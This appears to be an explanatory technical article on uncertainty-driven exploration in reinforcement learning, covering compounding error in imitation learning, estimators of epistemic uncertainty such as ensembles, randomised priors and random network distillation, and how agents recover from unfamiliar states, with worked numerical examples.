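# Uncertainty-driven exploration in reinforcement learning and recovery from unfamiliar states

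## What goes wrong when a trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) and a new state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. Agents trained this way have played Atari games and StarCraft well, controlled the magnets of fusion reactors and steered stratospheric balloons. But such agents typically do not transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in, as Biedenkapp notes in *Contextual Intelligence* (2026).

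Uncertainty-driven exploration is one proposed remedy. During training, it steers the agent towards states it has little experience of, in the hope that fewer states will be unfamiliar later and that the agent will have practised getting out of bad ones. Whether this works depends on why unfamiliar states cause trouble, and a very small example shows most of the problem.

### A world of 25 cells

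Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) use a five-by-five grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Every training episode starts in the corner (0, 0). Reaching the goal at (4, 0), the other end of the same edge, gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04. The best route is four moves straight along the edge, for a total reward of 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88.

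One standard way to find that route is Q-learning. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent keeps a table of guesses, one for each cell and action, and after every move it revises one entry by the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ a step size, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. The update moves the old guess towards the reward plus the best guess available in the next cell. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity, the entry for stepping from (3, 0) into the goal becomes 2 when the agent first makes that move. On a later pass the entry for moving right from (2, 0) becomes 2 − 0.04 = 1.96, then the one before it becomes 1.92, and finally the starting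 cell's entry becomes 1.88. Information about the goal spreads backwards one cell at a time, but only through cells that the agent visits.

Once the entries along the edge are the highest, the agent keeps taking that route. Q-learners usually make some random moves, so the agent will occasionally leave the edge, but it will seldom get as far as the opposite side of the grid. In their test, Jiang and colleagues start an episode at (0, 4). This cell is not difficult, as the goal is eight moves away and the best total is 1.72. But the table entries there may have had only a few updates, or none, and the agent will still follow them.

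The state-action distribution describes how often an agent meets each state and takes each action there. Its support is the set of state-action pairs that the training data covers at all. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the training data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the dataset is supplied, so an agent that has settled into a routine mostly collects more data about that routine. This is a problem for the guarantee that Q-learning converges, which assumes that the agent samples state-action pairs often enough, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Successive states in an episode are also often near-duplicates, so the effective dataset is smaller than the number of steps suggests.

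Realistic problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values and generalises from the states in the data to similar ones, which helps up to a point. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang et al., 2024) defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) state as one that the agent may reach in use but that has zero density in the training data. Read literally, this covers almost every state in a continuous world, so most people reserve the term for states that are also far from the data. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. The updates never involve OOD states, so the policy's behaviour in them is untrained, and one bad action can take the agent even further from the data.

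### Where the unfamiliar states come from

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a rule for how actions change the state, and a distribution over starting states. To describe differences between training and use, researchers extend this to a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of such processes indexed by a context that stays fixed within an episode. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number that determines the level. The agent typically trains on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. Zero-shot generalisation is performance in new contexts without further training.

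Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the possible shifts with a self-driving car. Driving in another city changes the starting states. Rain or dusk changes the observations, though the road is the same. A different road surface changes the dynamics, so the same turn of the wheel has a different effect. A new destination changes the reward, which is a different sort of problem because somebody has to tell the car about it. The grid world above is the mildest case because only the start changes, and the agent could have visited the troublesome cell during training. A car could not have visited the new city or driven on the new surface during training, so any benefit from exploration there needs a further argument. Research has also covered these cases unevenly, since 42 of the 55 benchmark environments in the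 survey vary the states and only 19 vary the dynamics.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on Atari games altered in ways that should make them easier or leave them no harder. Ordinary people with 10 to 15 minutes of practice improved on 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from raw pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

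An example from Pong hints at why trained agents can fail in unfamiliar states. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so agents learn to read the ball's height from that paddle. If the paddle freezes while the ball is crossing the screen, the agent's returns get worse. Everything on the screen is familiar, but the agent never saw that combination of ball and paddle positions in training. An agent's own habits can also create accidental regularities like this, an effect known as policy confounding.

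More data does not fix every failure, though. Biedenkapp gives a deliberately extreme example in which a hidden context is either 0 or 1, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and it earns a reward only if the two differ. Because the agent cannot see the context, whichever action it learns will be wrong half the time, however long it trains.

### Errors that feed on themselves

Unlike all these shifts, drift occurs without any change in the environment. The agent makes a small mistake and reaches a slightly unusual state, where it is a little more likely to make another mistake, and so on. The classical analysis of drift comes from imitation learning, where the agent copies an expert's recorded actions instead of pursuing a reward. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the recordings.

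Suppose an agent trained to copy an expert picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. A mistake at any step may take the agent to a state the expert never showed it, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, making up to $T$ more mistakes. The extra cost can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares this older bound with a better one. If the agent errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the states *it reaches itself*, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

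A toy problem that they cite puts numbers on this. The learner predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. In training that previous item is always correct; in use it is the learner's own last answer. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

For an error rate of one in a thousand this gives:

| Steps $T$ | Expected mistakes in the toy problem | Quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$ | Linear bound $uT\epsilon$ with $u = 5$ |
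|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 17.7 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 284 | 1,000 | 5 |

Doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes. By 1,000 steps the growth is flattening, because the learner cannot do worse than a coin flip here. The linear column depends heavily on the assumption that a slip is easy to undo. If one wrong step sends a robot off a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

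Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), achieves a low error rate in the states the agent itself reaches. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats the process. In a racing game whose track floats in space, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the expert's laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

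In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because no demonstration had begun from that position.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, can achieve linear error growth without further help from the expert. Their result requires a deterministic expert that the learner's model can represent exactly and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps. Under those conditions, much of the quadratic penalty came from the older method and its analysis.

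The problem can be worse for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. They also found that plain cloning limits this compounding if the expert's data is sufficiently spread out.

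That exception matters for exploration. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) bases a method on it, adding random noise while the expert is acting so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. This provably prevents errors from compounding exponentially, without anyone having to observe the learner's failures first. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as DAgger-style methods. Broader data around good behaviour can therefore replace data on the agent's own mistakes, at least when there is an expert to demonstrate the corrections, but a reinforcement learner has to find those corrections by itself.

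Drift may not explain every failure. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why robots that imitate people often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. Compounding error, the usual explanation, contributed in their experiments, but much less than the human demonstrators' reliance on memory, which the robot's policy lacked.

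Language models also drift, and researchers can test the cause directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

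### Two kinds of uncertainty

To tell when a state is unfamiliar, an agent needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks with experience. In the unvisited corner of the grid, for example, a few visits are enough to learn the value of each move. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more experience does not reduce it. If a coin toss gives a reward of 1 or 0, an agent can estimate the average very well after a thousand tosses but still cannot predict the next one. An agent that sought out unpredictable outcomes would therefore keep tossing the coin, even with little left to learn.

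The distinction between noise and lack of knowledge is less clear in a family of environments. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same state can have different values in different environments. An agent that cannot tell which environment it is in will treat this variation as noise, although a better-informed observer would not.

### Why seek the unfamiliar in order to be on familiar ground?

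An exploration bonus is an amount added to a reward or value estimate to draw the agent towards uncertain states or actions. Using one to prevent failures in unfamiliar states seems backwards, because it encourages the agent to enter those states.

The arithmetic of a simple bonus shows how the two fit together. In one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tried on the grid, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

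$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\log(t)/N(s,a)}$$

where $t$ counts all steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength. Take $c = 1$ and $t = 1{,}000$. An action tried once gets a bonus of about 2.6, more than any reward in the grid, so the agent goes and tries it again. An action tried 100 times gets about 0.26. The bonus wears itself out as the visits mount up. Familiarity belongs to the agent's data and not to the place, so a state that is unfamiliar early in training can be well supported by the end.

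Rewarding novelty only works while the agent is collecting new data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so researchers penalize novelty instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) and *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) both subtract the kind of novelty measure used elsewhere as a bonus. This uncertainty penalty is meant to keep the agent away from actions the dataset does not cover. Whether to reward or penalize novelty depends on whether the agent can still learn from visiting a state and how much harm a bad visit would do. A crash in a simulator does little damage and gives the agent something to learn from, but a crash on a real road after training has ended does real harm and teaches the agent nothing.

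### Three routes to self-correction

Self-correction is an agent's recovery from a mistake or an unfamiliar state without outside help. Researchers use the term in at least three senses. The grid-world agent, placed at (0, 4) again, can serve as an example.

The agent may have explored this corner during training. Its table then holds sound values there, and it walks to the goal without a special recovery step. This is *widening the support in training*. Jiang and colleagues compare it in spirit to DAgger, since both teach the agent to handle situations that would otherwise be rare in its data. Its weakness is that all the work happens during training, so it covers only the states that training could reach and those the network generalises to.

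The agent may instead recognise that it has no useful values for the unfamiliar state and try moves to see what happens. This is *exploring when lost*. Kirk and colleagues' formal definition of zero-shot generalisation permits it, because policies can depend on the whole history of an episode. An agent may therefore adapt within the episode as long as it gets no extra training. After a move or two, it may be able to identify a hidden context that looked like pure noise in training. But it needs time to experiment, and its experiments must not be fatal.

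In the remaining case, called *returning to the support*, the agent heads for the edge of the grid, where its value estimates are good, and continues from there. Mao and colleagues train this behavior by adding random noise to states from the dataset and rewarding the policy for actions that lead back to states in the data, especially valuable ones. A simulated robot that starts upside down and has to right itself is another example.

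In this grid, returning to the familiar path adds no extra moves, because going straight down and then along the edge takes eight moves, as few as any other route. If a wall blocked the edge, however, the familiar path would be the wrong place to go, and an agent that experiments might find a way around. Exploring and returning to the support require opposite moves, but the agent's uncertainty about the corner is equally high with or without the wall, so it can't choose between them based on uncertainty alone.

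## How does an agent estimate what it does not know, and when is the estimate wrong?

In the five-by-five grid, an agent can measure its epistemic uncertainty by counting visits. If rewards are normally distributed around a fixed mean, the variance of the agent's estimate of that mean is proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ visits. The standard deviation is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as is the count-based bonus.

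Counting state visits doesn't work in large worlds. A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every state would have a count of zero or one, even if the agent had seen thousands of similar states. Most other estimators try to derive something like a count from a neural network.

### Pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count replaces the tally with a density model, which estimates how common a state has been in the data. If the model gives a new image a high probability, the agent treats the image as familiar and the exploration bonus is small.

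O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive another substitute from linear regression. They describe each state by a vector of features $\phi(s)$ and stack the vectors of all the states where the agent has taken action $a$ into a matrix $\Phi_a$. The inverse count is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{\hat n(s,a)} = \phi(s)^\top(\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a)^{-1}\phi(s)$$

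With one feature per grid cell, this gives exactly $1/n$. With shared features, a visit to one state also lowers the estimate for similar states. In a deep network, the outputs of the last hidden layer can serve as the features, though this ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network has learned to predict reward in Breakout, its features tend to respond to the ball but not to changes in the background. But a detail that made no difference in training may matter after deployment, and an estimate built on these features could miss it.

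A state can also be rarely visited but well understood. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a linear bandit, a problem with no sequence of states. The agent picks a point $x$, described by $d$ numbers, and receives the reward $x^\top\theta^*$ plus some noise. The $d$ weights in $\theta^*$ are unknown but the same everywhere, so on the order of $d$ well-chosen measurements are enough to estimate them. A count-based agent treats each region of the space separately, so it needs on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ measurements to get within a distance $\epsilon$ of every point. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about ten billion measurements instead of about ten.

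A density model can also make the opposite mistake, giving hardly any bonus to a state that looks almost like a common one but requires a different action.

### Networks that disagree

An ensemble estimates uncertainty about values more directly. Several networks start from different random weights and learn the same task. They all have to fit the same values where data is plentiful, but their predictions can differ elsewhere, so the spread of those predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Members that share most of one network and differ only in their final layers are called heads.

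Bootstrapped DQN applies this ensemble approach to the deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning. To make the members differ more, it gives each one a random share of the data. In Osband and colleagues' version, each recorded step has a 50% chance of entering a given member's dataset.

Ensemble members can agree even where there is no data, which makes the uncertainty estimate too low. Osband and colleagues fitted small networks to 11 points on a line, where the target was zero at the first ten points and positive at the last. A plain ensemble fitted the points and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere, even far outside the range of the data. A bootstrapped ensemble did better on the right, where the last point influenced some members more than others. On the left, every member had only zeros to fit, so the members agreed almost completely on zero. An agent that has not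 yet found a reward has the same problem, because resampling a record of zero rewards will never produce a member that predicts a positive one.

Their remedy is to add a randomised prior function to each member:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

Here $p_k$ is a network with fixed random weights, and training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data. Suppose the true value of some action is 0, and the priors of two members are 3 and −2. With enough data, the trainable parts settle at −3 and 2, so both sums equal 0. In a state without data, training does not make the trainable parts cancel the priors, so the members usually disagree, and some of them will be optimistic. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the data, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that the data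 justifies. For deep networks, they offer this result as a sanity check, not a guarantee.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, whereas dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network by running it repeatedly with a random selection of its units switched off each time. But the fraction switched off is normally fixed in advance, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulates. Osband and colleagues prove that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. An agent that relies on it cannot distinguish one experience from a thousand identical ones, and in a choice between two slot machines it keeps picking the worse one at a steady rate forever. Later versions use the data to tune the fraction switched off, which helps in the long run, but there is no guarantee of how quickly.

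### Errors of prediction and the noisy TV

Random network distillation (RND) also starts from a network with fixed random weights, the target. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on every state the agent visits. The novelty of a state is the remaining error,

$$\|f_{\text{predictor}}(s)-f_{\text{target}}(s)\|^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, and the predictor can match it only where it has been trained. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is nearly the same as a randomised prior. The target serves as the prior, and the error is the part of it that the trainable network has not yet cancelled.

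An agent can instead predict what its actions will do. The simplest version, often called curiosity, rewards the agent whenever the next observation differs from its prediction. This leads to the noisy-TV problem. If the environment contains a television showing random static, the agent cannot predict the next frame, so it keeps getting rewarded and may watch indefinitely. Counting how often it has seen each frame would not help, since almost every frame of static is new.

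When observations are random, disagreement between several learned dynamics models is a better signal than prediction error. Suppose the next observation is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The best single prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent sees. But all the models end up predicting about 0.5, so their disagreement goes to zero and the agent stops seeking out the tosses. This takes some data, because noise alone can make the models disagree at first.

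Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use this signal in an agent that learns mostly from sequences imagined by its own model of the world. They train $K$ small networks $f_k$ to predict an encoding of the next observation and measure

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2$$

where $\bar f$ is their average prediction. The agent receives a bonus proportional to $u$. The same number also works as a filter, because the method throws out an imagined sequence if too many of its steps have unusually high uncertainty for their position in the sequence. This draws the agent towards the edge of what the model predicts well but keeps it from learning much from fantasies beyond that edge. After 100,000 training steps in a driving simulator, the agent averaged a reward of 476 and a distance of 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 for DreamerV3, the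 method it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, 3,064 against 2,449, though about the same in proportion to the distance driven.

### Carrying uncertainty back from later states

A cell can be thoroughly familiar and still be the doorway to an unexplored room. A local count misses this, so an agent that wants to find the room needs some way of passing uncertainty backwards, as the Bellman update does with reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues' uncertainty Bellman equation does that:

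$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

The local uncertainty $\nu$ comes from the agent's limited knowledge of the reward and next state for this action. When the agent stores its estimates in a table, $\nu$ is at most a constant divided by the visit count. The sum averages the uncertainty at the next step under the agent's policy $\pi$ and its current beliefs $P$ about transitions. The discount factor is squared because $u$ is a variance.

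For a fixed policy, and without discounting, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the solution is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the Q-value. The proof assumes that average rewards lie in a known range and that the agent never returns to a state within an episode. (Treating the same place at two different times as two states takes care of the second condition.)

The uncertainty Bellman equation adds up variances rather than standard deviations, which affects how an agent explores. Suppose one action gives a single uncertain reward of variance 1, and another starts a chain of ten states, each with an independent reward of variance 0.1. After 100 tries of each, their values are equally uncertain, with a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. But many exploration methods give a bonus at each state in proportion to the standard deviation there. The single reward then gets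 a bonus of 0.1, while the chain gets $10\times\sqrt{0.1/100}\approx 0.32$. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often to make the bonuses equal, only because the chain is longer. In a simulation where the single reward was the better choice, an agent with such bonuses took much longer to settle on it than one using the uncertainty Bellman equation.

Replacing DQN's random moves with exploration based on a learned version of $u$ improved scores in 51 of 57 Atari games. The version that carried uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time raised the median score from 79% to 126% of a human expert's. Its mean score fell from 689% to 440%, although one game, Atlantis, dominates the mean. The theorem does not cover this method, because the policy keeps changing as it learns, states recur and the local uncertainty is only approximate. The paper therefore describes the method as a heuristic.

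Passing uncertainty backwards can also go badly wrong, because the Bellman update trains one estimate on another, which is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the random data shares above). Suppose one state always leads to a second without reward, and the second state's value has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The first state's value should have the same mean and standard deviation. Osband and colleagues show that if a method treats the two values as independent and fits the first state's distribution with the usual squared error, the best fit has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so the uncertainty is lost in one step. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this because each member learns from its own predictions. If two members' estimates for the second state are 3 and 7, their estimates for the first will also be 3 and 7.

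Jiang and colleagues add other sources of error, such as targets that shift during training and networks with limited capacity. They note that most research on uncertainty estimates concerns supervised learning, where these problems are absent or milder. They think even a biased estimate helps exploration. This seems right as long as the bias does not cause the agent to overlook whole regions.

### Acting on an estimate

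The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate $u$ is as a reward bonus. The agent trains on $r + w\,u$, where $r$ is the task reward and $w$ sets how much novelty counts relative to the task. Since the bonus is part of the reward, ordinary value learning carries it back to earlier states, so the agent will plan a route to somewhere new.

An upper confidence bound leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent ranks its actions. It picks the action with the highest

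$$Q(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value estimate. This treats each action as being about as good as it could plausibly be. If the action disappoints, the agent has at least learned something, and $\sigma$ falls. The count-based rule that Jiang and colleagues used on the grid has this form.

Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a well-known action has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a poorly known one has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With $\beta=1$, the upper confidence bounds are 5.1 and 6, so an agent that maximizes the upper confidence bound takes the poorly known action every time until its estimate changes. If the beliefs are normal distributions, Thompson sampling takes that action about three times in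 ten.

Thompson sampling with an ensemble needs no explicit variance. Osband and colleagues' agent picks one member at random at the start of each episode and follows that member's values to the end. This persistence is important in their chain task, where the agent makes $N$ moves and earns a reward of 1 only if every move is to the right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so moving right looks like a mistake until the agent has found the reward. An agent that explores with random moves needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, or about $10^{18}$ for a chain of 60. With 20 members and randomised priors, the number grew roughly as $N^3$, which is on the order of 200,000 for a chain of 60. Some member usually assigns a high value to states a little further along, and when the agent follows that member, it continues to the end of the chain. Bootstrapping without priors beat random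 moves, but neither it nor a bonus based on the true visit counts scaled to the long chains.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis argue that constant pressure to explore can hinder an agent. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (2026), they describe a frozen lake with a single safe path among holes. The agent has learned the first part of the path and wants to extend it. If it moves randomly 10% of the time, it will complete 30 known steps without a random move in only about 4% of episodes. A bonus for uncertain states is worse still, because it draws the agent towards all the unvisited tiles off the path, most of which are holes.

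Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis' method switches between exploring and exploiting within an episode. At each step the agent draws its action from a distribution centred on the learned policy, with a spread proportional to its uncertainty about the current state. On the known path the spread is small, so the agent repeats what it has learned, but at the end of the path it starts to experiment. Some episodes use a constant spread instead, in case the known path is not the best one. In their experiments, mostly on simulated robots, the method outperformed the original exploration method that used the same uncertainty measure.

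This efficiency may make it harder for the agent to recover from unfamiliar states later. Because the agent stays on the path until it ends, it collects few examples of what to do after leaving it partway.

### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

All these rules go wrong if the estimate mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. To separate the two, researchers use networks that predict a distribution of returns (the total reward from a given point on). *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a study of autonomous driving, describes this distribution by its quantiles, the values below which a given share of outcomes fall. The spread of the quantiles within one network reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much outcomes vary by chance.

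That spread alone is no guide to exploration. Osband and colleagues compare a fair coin that pays 1 or 0 with a certain reward slightly below 1, and assume the agent already knows both exactly. An agent that mistakes the distribution of returns for its own uncertainty will sample a 1 for the coin half the time, and will then choose the coin. If the certain reward is 0.9, the agent loses an average of 0.4 each time it chooses the coin, or about 200 over 1,000 steps. It never improves because it has nothing left to learn.

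An ensemble of return distributions contains both kinds of uncertainty. Write $q_{k,i}$ for the $i$-th of $N$ quantiles predicted by head $k$ of $K$. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes the split

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}_k\,[q_{k,i}],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\operatorname{Var}_i\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{k,i}\right]$$

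The epistemic part is the variance across heads at each quantile, averaged over all quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance of the quantiles after averaging each one across heads. The two parts add up to the variance of all the predicted numbers.

An example with two heads and two quantiles shows the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For action A, one head predicts (0, 10) and the other (2, 12). The predictions differ by 2 at each quantile, which gives an epistemic variance of 1. The averaged quantiles are 1 and 11, so the aleatoric variance is 25. For action B, the heads predict (5, 5) and (9, 9). Each head predicts a single outcome with no spread, but the two predictions differ by 4, which gives an epistemic variance of 4. The averaged quantiles are both 7, so the aleatoric variance is 0.

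| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 |
| Epistemic variance | 1 | 4 |
| Aleatoric variance | 25 | 0 |
| Mean + epistemic standard deviation | 7 | 9 |
| Mean + total standard deviation | 11.1 | 9 |

With a coefficient of 1 on the standard deviation, an upper confidence bound that uses epistemic uncertainty selects B, and trying B once would show which head is right. A bound that uses total uncertainty selects the noisy action A, and, as with the noisy TV, more experience doesn't correct this choice. If the heads come to agree on (1, 11) for A, its epistemic variance is 0, but its total standard deviation is still 5 and its score is 11, so the agent keeps choosing A and never tries B.

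A single head gives a poor estimate of even the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. If two heads predict quantiles of (0, 10) and (4, 8), their variances are 25 and 4, which average 14.5. Averaging the quantiles first gives (2, 9), which has a variance of only 12.25. The 2.25 difference comes from the heads' disagreement about how noisy the action is.

Jiang and colleagues use this split to guide exploration in Procgen, where they also compared it with total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same split to decide which stored experiences an agent should train on again.

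### Do the estimates rise in altered environments?

An uncertainty estimate that works in training might still miss an unfamiliar state later. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* by combining DQN with four estimators. They used three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

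Two of these were dropout and an ensemble of 80 independently trained networks without randomised priors. The third was deep kernel learning, in which a network turns each state into a short vector and the uncertainty grows with the vector's distance from a set of learned reference points. Unlike the other three, it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The fourth was PostNet, an evidential network that estimates how densely the training data covers the region around each state's vector and falls back on a very broad prior belief where coverage is thin.

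During training, only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell. The other methods' estimates rose or failed to settle, even as the agents improved at the task. Charpentier and colleagues then replaced the observations with random noise unrelated to the agent's actions. Deep kernel learning and PostNet distinguished these states from normal ones very well, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly.

Pure noise is an easy test, however, because nothing in it resembles the task. The theorems behind the two successful methods also concern extreme inputs, showing that uncertainty becomes high when a state's values grow without limit. In practice, an unfamiliar state may have ordinary values in an unusual combination, as in the Pong example with the frozen paddle.

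The graded tests are closer to that case. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled the agent's observations by random amounts, disturbed its actions, or changed physical quantities such as gravity and pole length. Stronger disturbances of the observations and actions lowered every agent's reward. Deep kernel learning and PostNet assigned higher uncertainty to most kinds of disturbance. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the methods is guaranteed to detect them. In one LunarLander demonstration with heavily disturbed observations, PostNet's uncertainty rose sharply as the craft neared the ground, but the agent had no procedure for responding to it, and the craft crashed.

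The same study found that agents did better in disturbed environments when they chose actions by sampling from epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty. All the agents had trained with the same mixture of greedy and random moves and differed only in how they chose actions during the test, so the result doesn't show that training with uncertainty-driven exploration makes agents more robust. Sampling from aleatoric uncertainty is also a weak baseline, because it makes an agent gamble on noisy outcomes for no benefit.

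### Three faults and their repairs

Diaz-Bone and colleagues investigate why exploration based on value uncertainty works in some environments but not in others. They find three faults in existing methods and combine fixes for them in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

An agent's estimated uncertainty can wrongly collapse in the gaps between clusters of data, even with randomised priors. The prior is usually a small random network, which is close to a straight line over the range of the data, so cancelling it at a few points nearly cancels it everywhere. DEVOTE instead builds its priors from random cosine waves, with a length scale that controls how quickly they vary and therefore how far from a visited state the uncertainty returns.

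The estimators were tested on eight standard regression datasets. One measure was how well each estimator separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones on which its predictions were poor, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The other was the correlation between its uncertainty and the size of its error across all inputs.

| Estimator | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
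| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors are best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the plain bootstrapped ensemble is better at ranking errors, though its uncertainty still correlates only weakly with its actual error. An agent looking for new places to visit mostly needs to detect unfamiliar inputs. A method chosen for that purpose may not rank errors well, which an agent needs when deciding how far to trust its own value estimates.

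The next fault arises when uncertainty passes backwards through the Bellman update. With a fixed prior $g$ added to the Q-value, the trainable network behaves as though it were learning from a reward of

$$r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a)$$

The random prior functions that keep an ensemble diverse also add noise to its value estimates. If a move gives no reward, but the prior is −2 before it and 3 after it, then with $\gamma$ near 1 the network has to fit a reward of about 5. DEVOTE uses separate networks to estimate value and uncertainty. A base network learns values from the real rewards alone, a corrector learns to cancel the prior in visited states, and a third network propagates whatever the corrector fails to cancel back to earlier states. The exploring policy maximises the base value plus both uncertainty terms, the uncancelled remainder and its propagated value, which makes it a form of upper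 confidence bound.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this repair on a cart-and-pole task with a fixed policy, so that exploration played no part. Standard training gave nearly the same uncertainty for common and rare states. With separate networks, uncertainty fell in the states the policy visited often and stayed high elsewhere. Both methods still gave badly wrong values in some rarely visited states.

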